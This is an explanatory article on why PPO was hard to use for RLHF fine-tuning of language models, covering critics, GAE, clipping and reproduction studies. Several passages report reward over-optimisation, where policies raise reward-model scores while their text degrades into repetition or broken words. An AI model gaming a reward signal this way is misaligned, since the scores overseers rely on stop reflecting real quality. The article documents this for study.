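# Why PPO was hard to use for fine-tuning language models, and what replaced it

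## What does PPO do when it fine-tunes a language model?

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and first tested on simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. From 2019 to about 2023, PPO was the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). PPO had a reputation for being very hard to get working outside the laboratories that had introduced it. Many developers have since moved to simpler algorithms, chiefly REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO.

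Those simpler algorithms all leave out the critic, a second neural network that PPO trains alongside the language model. The critic's role depends on how PPO treats a piece of text, and that role determines what the algorithms lose without it.

### The training pipeline

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Pretraining on a large body of text makes a model good at continuing documents. Answering requests helpfully is a different skill, and RLHF is one way to train it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the version of RLHF that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, and most later work copied it.

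The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to about 13,000 prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Next, labellers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. These rankings are used to train a reward model, a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs one number for a whole response instead of token probabilities. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its responses score well under the reward model. This last stage uses about 31,000 prompts and needs no further human labels, because the reward model scores the responses.

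The pipeline collects comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Absolute marks work badly too. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that labellers struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

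$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance. Training picks the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

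### Why OpenAI's researchers used PPO

Much of the explanation is that each project reused earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI took a ready-made version of PPO from the company's public code library and left most of its settings at their defaults. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the algorithm with some modifications for a larger project on summarising Reddit posts. The InstructGPT team then followed the summarisation project's method.

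PPO also had advantages as a starting point. It takes several training steps on each batch of experience, where the plain method takes one (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). This reuse is attractive for language models because generating the text takes much of the time. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, already allowed larger steps safely by putting a hard limit on how far each update could move the system. But it needed a more complicated optimiser and did not work with networks that include random noise or share parameters between tasks. PPO got a similar effect by changing a few lines of the plain method's code.

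The evidence for PPO came from small problems. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, PPO scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The same objective without PPO's safeguard scored −0.39. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than a rival algorithm, ACER, winning 30 games to 18 on average score over training, though ACER won 28 to 19 on the last hundred episodes. The robot policies had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from scratch. None of these experiments tested PPO on a pretrained model with billions of parameters, which is a very different starting point. Still, Lambert notes in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF that PPO was by far the best understood algorithm of its kind at the time, and that it clearly outperformed the plain method outside language.

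PPO also caught on because the models trained with it did well. Labellers preferred the summaries of Stiennon's 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Labellers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results show that the pipeline as a whole worked, but not how much of the improvement came from PPO and how much from the human data.

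### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard way to describe text generation in these terms. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with all tokens written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$. Appending the chosen token to the text produces the next state. A response of $T$ tokens is therefore a sequence of $T$ decisions, each with tens of thousands of options (GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens).

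The reward model scores only finished responses, so only the last token receives a reward from it. If a 48-token summary gets a poor score, the score doesn't show which tokens lowered it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and much of PPO is designed to deal with it.

Ouyang and colleagues also describe the task as a bandit problem, meaning one with a single choice and an immediate reward. The model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Both descriptions are correct. The OpenAI teams applied PPO token by token, so they needed a critic. The methods that later replaced it mostly give every token in a response the same credit.

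PPO does not train on the raw score alone. It also charges the policy for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the policy gave a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gives it 0.1. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the penalty for that token is about 0.07. If the policy has made a token less likely, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. The sum of the logarithms over a response, averaged over many samples, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability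 distribution is from another. This is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing and keeps its responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive continuations without the penalty, it produced strings of repeated and broken words that their sentiment scorer rated highly.

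The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues also give. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Stiennon's main runs, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Computing this policy directly would require scoring every possible response, which is infeasible, and real training runs stop well short of it. In a small test case where Ziegler's team could estimate the optimum by sampling, a clear gap remained after two million training responses, and longer training largely closed it. The policy a run produces therefore depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and chance, as well as on the objective.

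### The policy gradient and the baseline

To improve the policy, PPO needs to know which way to change $\theta$. The policy gradient supplies the direction:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the token the model chose. The size of the weight $\Psi_t$ scales the update, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

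The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the response, which gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but very noisy. If two responses to the same prompt score 10 and 11, both weights are positive, so training makes both more likely, and the slight preference for the better one emerges only after many samples. Subtracting 10.5 from each score changes the weights to −0.5 and +0.5, so training immediately makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

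The number to subtract is the baseline. It may depend on the state, though not on the token chosen there, and under that condition it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The reason is short. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and a constant multiplied by zero is still zero. A poor baseline makes learning slower and noisier without pulling it towards a wrong answer.

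A natural baseline is the value of the state, $V(s_t)$, which is the average reward still to come when the policy continues from $s_t$. Subtracting it leaves the advantage, $A_t$, which is how much more reward to expect after this token than after the policy's average choice at the same point. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the advantage gives almost the lowest noise of any choice for $\Psi_t$. But the true value of a half-written sentence is unknown, so PPO has to estimate it.

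### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic is a language model with a small output layer, the value head, that turns the model's internal state at each token into a single number, a prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ of the reward still to come, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both initialized the critic from the reward model, so that it started with some information about what makes a response good.

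The advantage estimates start from one-step errors. Write

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. RLHF usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discount, and the value after the last token is zero. The error $\delta_t$ measures how much the outlook improved when the policy wrote token $t$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman's 2015 paper, adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

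$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The hat marks an estimate, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

We can illustrate the effect of $\lambda$ with a three-token response, ignoring the KL penalty. The rewards for the tokens are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's predictions before each token are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, respectively. The one-step errors are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

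| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| One-step error | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token: 1 − 0.2, 1 − 0.4, 1 − 0.7. At λ = 0, each token gets only its own one-step error, so the first token's advantage depends only on the critic's first two predictions and not on the final reward of 1. Relying on the critic's own later predictions in this way is called bootstrapping. Stiennon's team used λ = 0.95, which keeps the advantages close to their λ = 1 values in a response this short.

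The choice of λ trades noise against bias. Suppose the critic is badly wrong about the second token and predicts 0.9 instead of 0.4. At λ = 1, the advantages become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. The second token gets too little credit, but the error only makes the baseline worse and doesn't bias the gradient. At λ = 0, they become 0.7, −0.2 and 0.3, so the critic's mistake leads training to make the second token less likely even though the response fully succeeded. Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias worse than noise, because more samples average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy no matter how much data one collects. When the critic is accurate, though, a low λ removes a lot of noise. The case for using PPO on language models therefore depends heavily on how accurate a critic one can train.

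The critic learns by ordinary regression. Lambert gives its target as the advantage estimate plus the critic's prediction from when the text was generated, $\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t)$, and training reduces the squared error

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, the targets are 1, 1 and 1 at λ = 1, and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 at λ = 0. With λ = 0, the first prediction moves towards the second, the second towards the third, and only the third towards the real outcome, so information about the reward travels backwards one token at a time, over many rounds of training.

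### The clipped objective

The policy gradient is valid for the policy that generated the text. After one update the policy has changed and the batch is slightly out of date. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio is the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Left to itself, an optimiser would keep raising this ratio wherever the advantage is positive. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximise a clipped version:

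$$L_{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

The second token of the example has an advantage of 0.6. If earlier steps on the same batch have raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.30, its ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. The minimum is 0.72, which stays the same if $\theta$ changes a little, so its gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing more until the next batch.

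If the advantage is −0.6 and the ratio is still 1.5, the terms are −0.90 and −0.72. The minimum is −0.90, so the clip does not apply. The policy has made a bad token more likely, and the objective keeps the full gradient that reverses this. Clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio further when it is already past the clip limit in the direction the advantage favors.

Clipping does not guarantee that a token's ratio stays within the limit. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio past 1.5, and nothing in the formula pulls it back. Clipping also has no effect at the first step on a batch, because every ratio is exactly 1. PPO with a single step per batch therefore reduces to the plain policy gradient with GAE, as Lambert notes.

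Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. Because clipping's starting point resets with each batch, many small changes can still add up to a large distance from the reference model.

### The training loop and its four networks

In each round, the policy generates a response to every prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the responses, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The critic predicts a value at each token, and GAE computes advantages from the rewards and predictions. The policy and the critic then train on the batch for several passes before the program discards it and generates a new one. Stiennon's 1.3-billion-parameter run used batches of 512 responses, with four passes over each batch,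 and generated a million responses in total over about 1,950 rounds.

| Network | What it does | Starting point | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Supervised fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Usually the reward model | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Fitted beforehand to human comparisons | No |
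| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Supervised fine-tuned model | No |

The four models can differ in size. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even with a 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved computation, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic. The policy and the critic can also share one network with two output layers, which saves memory. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because, in a shared network, early updates to the critic partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining.

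### What people mean when they call PPO unstable

Complaints about PPO's instability run together three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A run can collapse when an update is too large and damages the policy. The scores drop and the text becomes incoherent, which Zheng and colleagues describe as falling off a cliff. Recovery is difficult because the policy generates its own training data, so a damaged policy learns from the bad text it produces. PPO's designers had this failure in mind. The score of −0.39 without clipping came mostly from one simulated robot, a running cheetah, whose policy ended up worse than the random one it started from.

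Training metrics can also look good while the text gets worse, which is usually called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted quality kept rising but people's actual preference for the summaries fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in dialogue. Reward rose and the losses settled smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better, and the answers had become longer and more uniform. They called this "pattern collapse", a confusing name because the reward did not collapse.

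The fault in such a run lies in the score, which the optimiser raised as intended, so changing the algorithm will not fix it. Stiennon's team found that the quality of summaries also peaks and then declines without reinforcement learning, when one samples many summaries and keeps the one that an automatic metric rates highest.

The last problem is that results can vary even between runs with the same settings. Ziegler and colleagues reported that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so they were hard to compare. They added a controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the distance near a target. Bugs in the code can also change the results. In one of their runs, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, because the two errors together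 kept it close to natural language, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that labellers had been told to rate lowest. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Seed variation and over-optimisation can occur together. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) publicly rebuilt Stiennon's summarisation project and trained each model size with four random seeds. At 1 billion parameters, two of the runs drifted far from the reference model and earned higher reward than the others. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of those summaries had no spaces between words. The settings were the same across seeds, so this is seed variation, but it is also clearly over-optimisation. PPO may not be the main cause,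 since the reward models at that size agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

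## Why was PPO-based RLHF so hard to reproduce?

When Huang and colleagues rebuilt Stiennon's summarisation project in 2024, they had the original paper, its published code and its data. Their account of how to make the method work still lists 25 details, few of which follow from PPO's equations. They include how to pad short texts in a batch and what score to give a summary that never ends. Anyone who programs PPO from the equations has to make these choices, often without noticing, and some of them determine whether the run succeeds.

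### The same problem in games and robotics

Before PPO became a standard tool for language models, reinforcement learning researchers already knew that results could depend on how an algorithm was implemented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm that PPO simplified, and three of another algorithm, DDPG. For each algorithm, the three implementations ran with the same settings. The paper reported that performance could vary dramatically between codebases because of differences that publications often left out.

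OpenAI's own PPO code had the same problem. The company revised it several times, and its scores changed. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the version behind the original paper scored about 275 on the Atari game Breakout, a 2018 version scored 114, and the last version, from January 2020, scored about 409. Results from "the official implementation" could therefore differ more than threefold depending on the version. Of the 37 details, 13 apply to every kind of task and the rest to particular ones, such as Atari games or robots.

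In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much such details contribute. They found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or did not mention. For example, the code divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, set the initial weights in a special way, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. Almost none of these additions are specific to PPO, so the team could add them to TRPO too. They trained both algorithms with and without the additions on three simulated robots, and averaged each result over at least 80 trained policies.

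| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO as OpenAI shipped it outscores plain TRPO on all three robots. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO's lead on Hopper shrinks from 470 points to 47, and TRPO outscores PPO by 224 on Humanoid. The Humanoid result may slightly overstate TRPO's performance, because the team searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but kept OpenAI's standard combination for PPO. Even so, much of PPO's apparent advantage came from the code around the algorithm.

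The team also removed clipping, which PPO's inventors had presented as its main idea. With well-chosen additions, the unclipped version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831. It beat clipped PPO without the additions on every robot and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid, but it was clearly worse on Walker2d. This seems to contradict Schulman's original experiment, where the version without clipping scored −0.39. But Engstrom's team tuned the learning rate separately for each version, and on Walker2d and Humanoid the unclipped version's rate ended up five to eight times smaller. The smaller steps may have had much the same effect as clipping.

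Engstrom and colleagues also explain why clipping limits policy changes less than one might expect. Since the clip is inactive at the first step on each batch, the optimiser alone determines how far that step moves the policy. In their runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit of 1.2, although the average change in the policy stayed small when the settings were good. They suspect this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

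A much larger Google study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), put more than 50 implementation choices into one program and trained over 250,000 policies on five simulated robots. One of the most influential choices, which publications rarely mention, was the size of the initial weights in the policy's last layer. Making them 100 times smaller, so that the robot starts with small movements that hardly depend on what it observes, improved the score on Humanoid by 66%. The effects of other choices depended on the task. For example, rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on two robots but did significant harm on a third. Clipping changes in the critic's predictions, as OpenAI's code does, made results worse at every threshold tested.

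When the Google team picked all the choices at random, training made little or no progress. One badly scaled setting can prevent learning, and the chance of including at least one grows quickly with the number of settings. The team therefore varied the choices in small groups around a configuration that already worked. PPO's clipped objective then beat the alternatives they tested, which did not include TRPO, on four of the five robots. The core of the algorithm therefore matters, but its effect only shows when the rest of the program is set up well.

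Despite these findings, researchers have continued to treat different implementations as equivalent. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that did so and then tested five popular PPO implementations on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. The team traced the gaps mainly to differences in the code. When they repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of DDPG, two of its three outcomes reversed.

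### Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

Fine-tuning language models involves further implementation choices, because the program also has to generate text, convert it to tokens and score it with another network. In the 2023 post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra set out to reproduce Ziegler's 2019 experiments in modern software. To match the original program's learning curves, they first had to run that program.

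OpenAI had written its code in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that most researchers have since left for PyTorch. The code did not run on newer A100 graphics processors, and it ran out of memory on a single older V100 and on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. It worked only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, a setup that only Amazon's cloud service offered, at about $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's training data had also become corrupted or lost, so the team reproducing the work substituted similar public datasets without knowing whether this affected the results.

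Once the original was running, the team's own version produced nearly identical curves on two tasks: continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing it in a vividly descriptive one. The team gave up on Ziegler's summarisation tasks, which they called "time-consuming and brittle". A single run took almost four days, which came to nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. Reward went up during training, but the summaries were poor. Ziegler's summarisers had learned to copy relevant sentences from the source text, whereas one of the rebuilt ones responded to a long post about family relationships by repeating "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored this answer +2.09, according to the conference version of the post by Huang and colleagues.

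### How one constant in Adam changed the updates

The most surprising finding concerned Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients ($m$) and of their squares ($v$). It divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ so that parameters with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. Adam also adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and this shrinks the steps of parameters whose gradients are tiny. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping limit, which has the same symbol.

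Both averages start at zero and are too low at first. Adam compensates by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the steps and the decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.999. PyTorch corrects $v$ and then adds $\epsilon$. TensorFlow adds $\epsilon$ to the uncorrected $\sqrt{v}$ and moves the correction into the learning rate. Put into the same form, the two updates are

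$$\text{PyTorch: } \Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\hat m_t$ is the corrected average gradient. They differ only in the last term of the denominator. At the first step, $\sqrt{1-0.999}$ is about 0.032, so PyTorch's effective $\epsilon$ is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. After 100 steps it is still about three times smaller, and after 1,000 steps the gap is only about 20%. A programmer who copies the value of $\epsilon$ from one library to the other therefore gets larger updates at the start of training.

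How much larger PyTorch's update is depends on the gradient. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a parameter with a gradient of 0.01 moves on its first step by 99.9% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 97% in TensorFlow. With a gradient of 0.0001, it moves by 91% of the learning rate in PyTorch but only 24% in TensorFlow.

To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original program and used them to check their own program. They compared the first two epochs of training with PyTorch's Adam and with their own PyTorch version of Adam that used TensorFlow's formula.

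| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL between old and updated policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far, measured by KL, and clipping happened about 4.4 times as often. One token became 1.81 times as likely as when the model wrote it, although PPO's limit was 1.2. Changing the formula alone removed nearly all of the gap, so the formula was clearly the cause. The result also fits Engstrom's explanation that the optimiser controls the size of the early steps and clipping comes too late to prevent a large one.

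Both versions of Adam gave similar performance with the small GPT-2. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model. In one seed on the sentiment task, the divergence reached 17.5, although the program was meant to hold it near 6. Such spikes also change later rewards, because a larger divergence brings a larger KL penalty.

In robotics, by contrast, Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference between values of $\epsilon$. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that $\epsilon$ matters only for parameters with very small gradients, which may be more common in large language models than in small robot controllers. Whatever the reason, a list of the details that matter for robots is an unreliable guide to those that matter for text. The choice of $\epsilon$ was also easy to miss, because OpenAI's PPO code for games and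 robots fixed it at $10^{-5}$, a value that, according to the ICLR Blog Track, appears neither in the PPO paper nor among the program's adjustable settings.

### Dropout, temperature, padding and endings

Other details matter because PPO's formulas assume something that ordinary language model code does not guarantee.

Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of a network's internal units on each pass, which helps prevent overfitting in ordinary training. But PPO compares a token's probability in two passes. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.20 when the program records it, and 0.26 on the next pass because different units are off. The ratio is 1.3 before any learning has taken place. If the token's advantage is positive, PPO treats the ratio as already past the limit and learns nothing from the token. The KL penalty also compares probabilities from separate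 passes, so dropout adds noise to it too. Ziegler's team turned dropout off for policy training, and Huang and colleagues turned it off at every stage.

The sampling temperature causes a less visible mismatch. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and then converts the logits to probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before the conversion makes the model's choices less random. The 2024 project used 0.7. If two possible tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the model normally chooses the first 73% of the time, but at a temperature of 0.7 it does so 81% of the time. If the training code leaves out the division, it computes gradients for the 73% policy using text sampled from the 81% policy.

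The proof that a baseline does no harm requires the program to sample tokens from the same probabilities whose logarithms it differentiates. Here the two differ, so the terms no longer cancel. If both tokens in the example had an advantage of +1, the average update should be zero, since neither token is better. Instead, the average update raises the first token's logit in proportion to 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08, making an already likely token more likely. In an informal test for the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues found that without the division the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

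Padding causes problems before PPO starts. Texts in a batch must be the same length, so programs fill out the shorter ones with a padding token and exclude that token from the training loss. GPT-2 has no official padding token because its pretraining data consisted of documents joined end to end, so many programmers reuse the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops. The program then also excludes the token at the real end of each example from the loss, and the model does not learn to stop. Huang and colleagues report that a model trained this way often continues without ending, and they use a separate padding token to avoid the problem.

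A response without an end-of-sequence token is a particular problem in RLHF because the reward model cannot score it properly. Training fits the reward model's output only at that token, so its outputs at other tokens are not meaningful scores. For one summary, the 1-billion-parameter reward model produced −4.87 at the first word, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. If the program cut the summary off early and used the last available output, the score could be wrong by several points.

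The remedy is a rule that Huang's team call the "EOS trick", where EOS stands for end of sequence. The policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, 53 in their project. The program removes everything after the first EOS token and passes the rest to the reward model. If the response contains no EOS token, it gets a fixed score of −1. This gives every response a defined score and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

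The rule goes back to Ziegler's project, where a continuation scored −1 if it had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Huang's team suspected that Stiennon's team had used a similar rule, because the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended in time.

Scoring unfinished responses at −1 works as a penalty only if ordinary responses score higher. Huang's team shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which makes −1 somewhat worse than a typical human summary. But two sample summaries from their smallest supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. A policy that wrote such summaries would get a higher reward by never ending them. Whether −1 works therefore depends on how the program scales rewards and how good the policy already is, so a value that suits one project may not suit another.

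### The summarisation project of 2024

For the 2024 project, Huang and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with four seeds at each size. They used a single learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, throughout, whereas Stiennon's team had searched for a good rate separately at each stage.

Huang's team had to guess some details of the original. Stiennon's policy trained on a million responses, but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so the team assumed that the program had gone through the posts repeatedly. Stiennon's paper also mistakenly omits a square root, which the code includes, from the formula for the reward model's initial weights. In a layer 2,048 units wide, the two versions differ by a factor of about 45.

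The results improved with model size, as they had for OpenAI. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies both outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward models improved with size too, matching human preferences on 63%, 67% and 69% of validation pairs, from smallest to largest.

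The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and longer summaries won more often, possibly because the judge prefers length. But when the team compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat supervised training at every length, so length does not explain the whole improvement.

### Was PPO fragile or poorly documented?

PPO can reasonably be called fragile. A wrong temperature or a misplaced $\epsilon$ causes no crash or error message, and the reward may keep rising while the text gets worse. Even with every known detail in place, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised, though the poor reward models at that size may have been the cause.

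The reproductions suggest otherwise. In 2023 the rebuilt program followed OpenAI's curves closely once its details matched. A year later the summarisation recipe worked with one learning rate across three model sizes, which should not have been possible if the algorithm needed delicate tuning in each new setting. That result can't be cleanly compared with Huang's attempt at summarisation, abandoned as brittle only a year before, because the two differed in many ways, including their base models and the original code they followed.

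The 2024 project also does not show which details were necessary. The team tested the recipe as a whole and, apart from one experiment on rescaling rewards, did not remove the PPO details one at a time. They had chosen the task partly because summaries are short, take little compute to generate and are fairly easy to judge. Results on 53-token responses give little idea of how well the recipe would work on responses of several thousand tokens. The Adam mismatch probably wasn't enough to make training fail, since the larger models did well even though the 2024 code used PyTorch libraries with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the list of details includes no correction towards TensorFlow's formula.

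On balance, missing documentation explains a large part of PPO's reputation for being difficult, at least for short responses. A team working from the papers alone in 2022 had an incomplete description of the algorithm and could not tell a flaw in PPO from an error in its own code. Even with good documentation, each new implementation still has to get all these details right, and a mistake in one of them can look like the effect of an unlucky random seed.

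### Hidden details in newer algorithms

Most of the details in this list have little to do with the critic. Simpler algorithms also require an optimiser, a sampling temperature and a rule for unfinished responses, so switching away from PPO removes only some of the places where a reproduction can go wrong.

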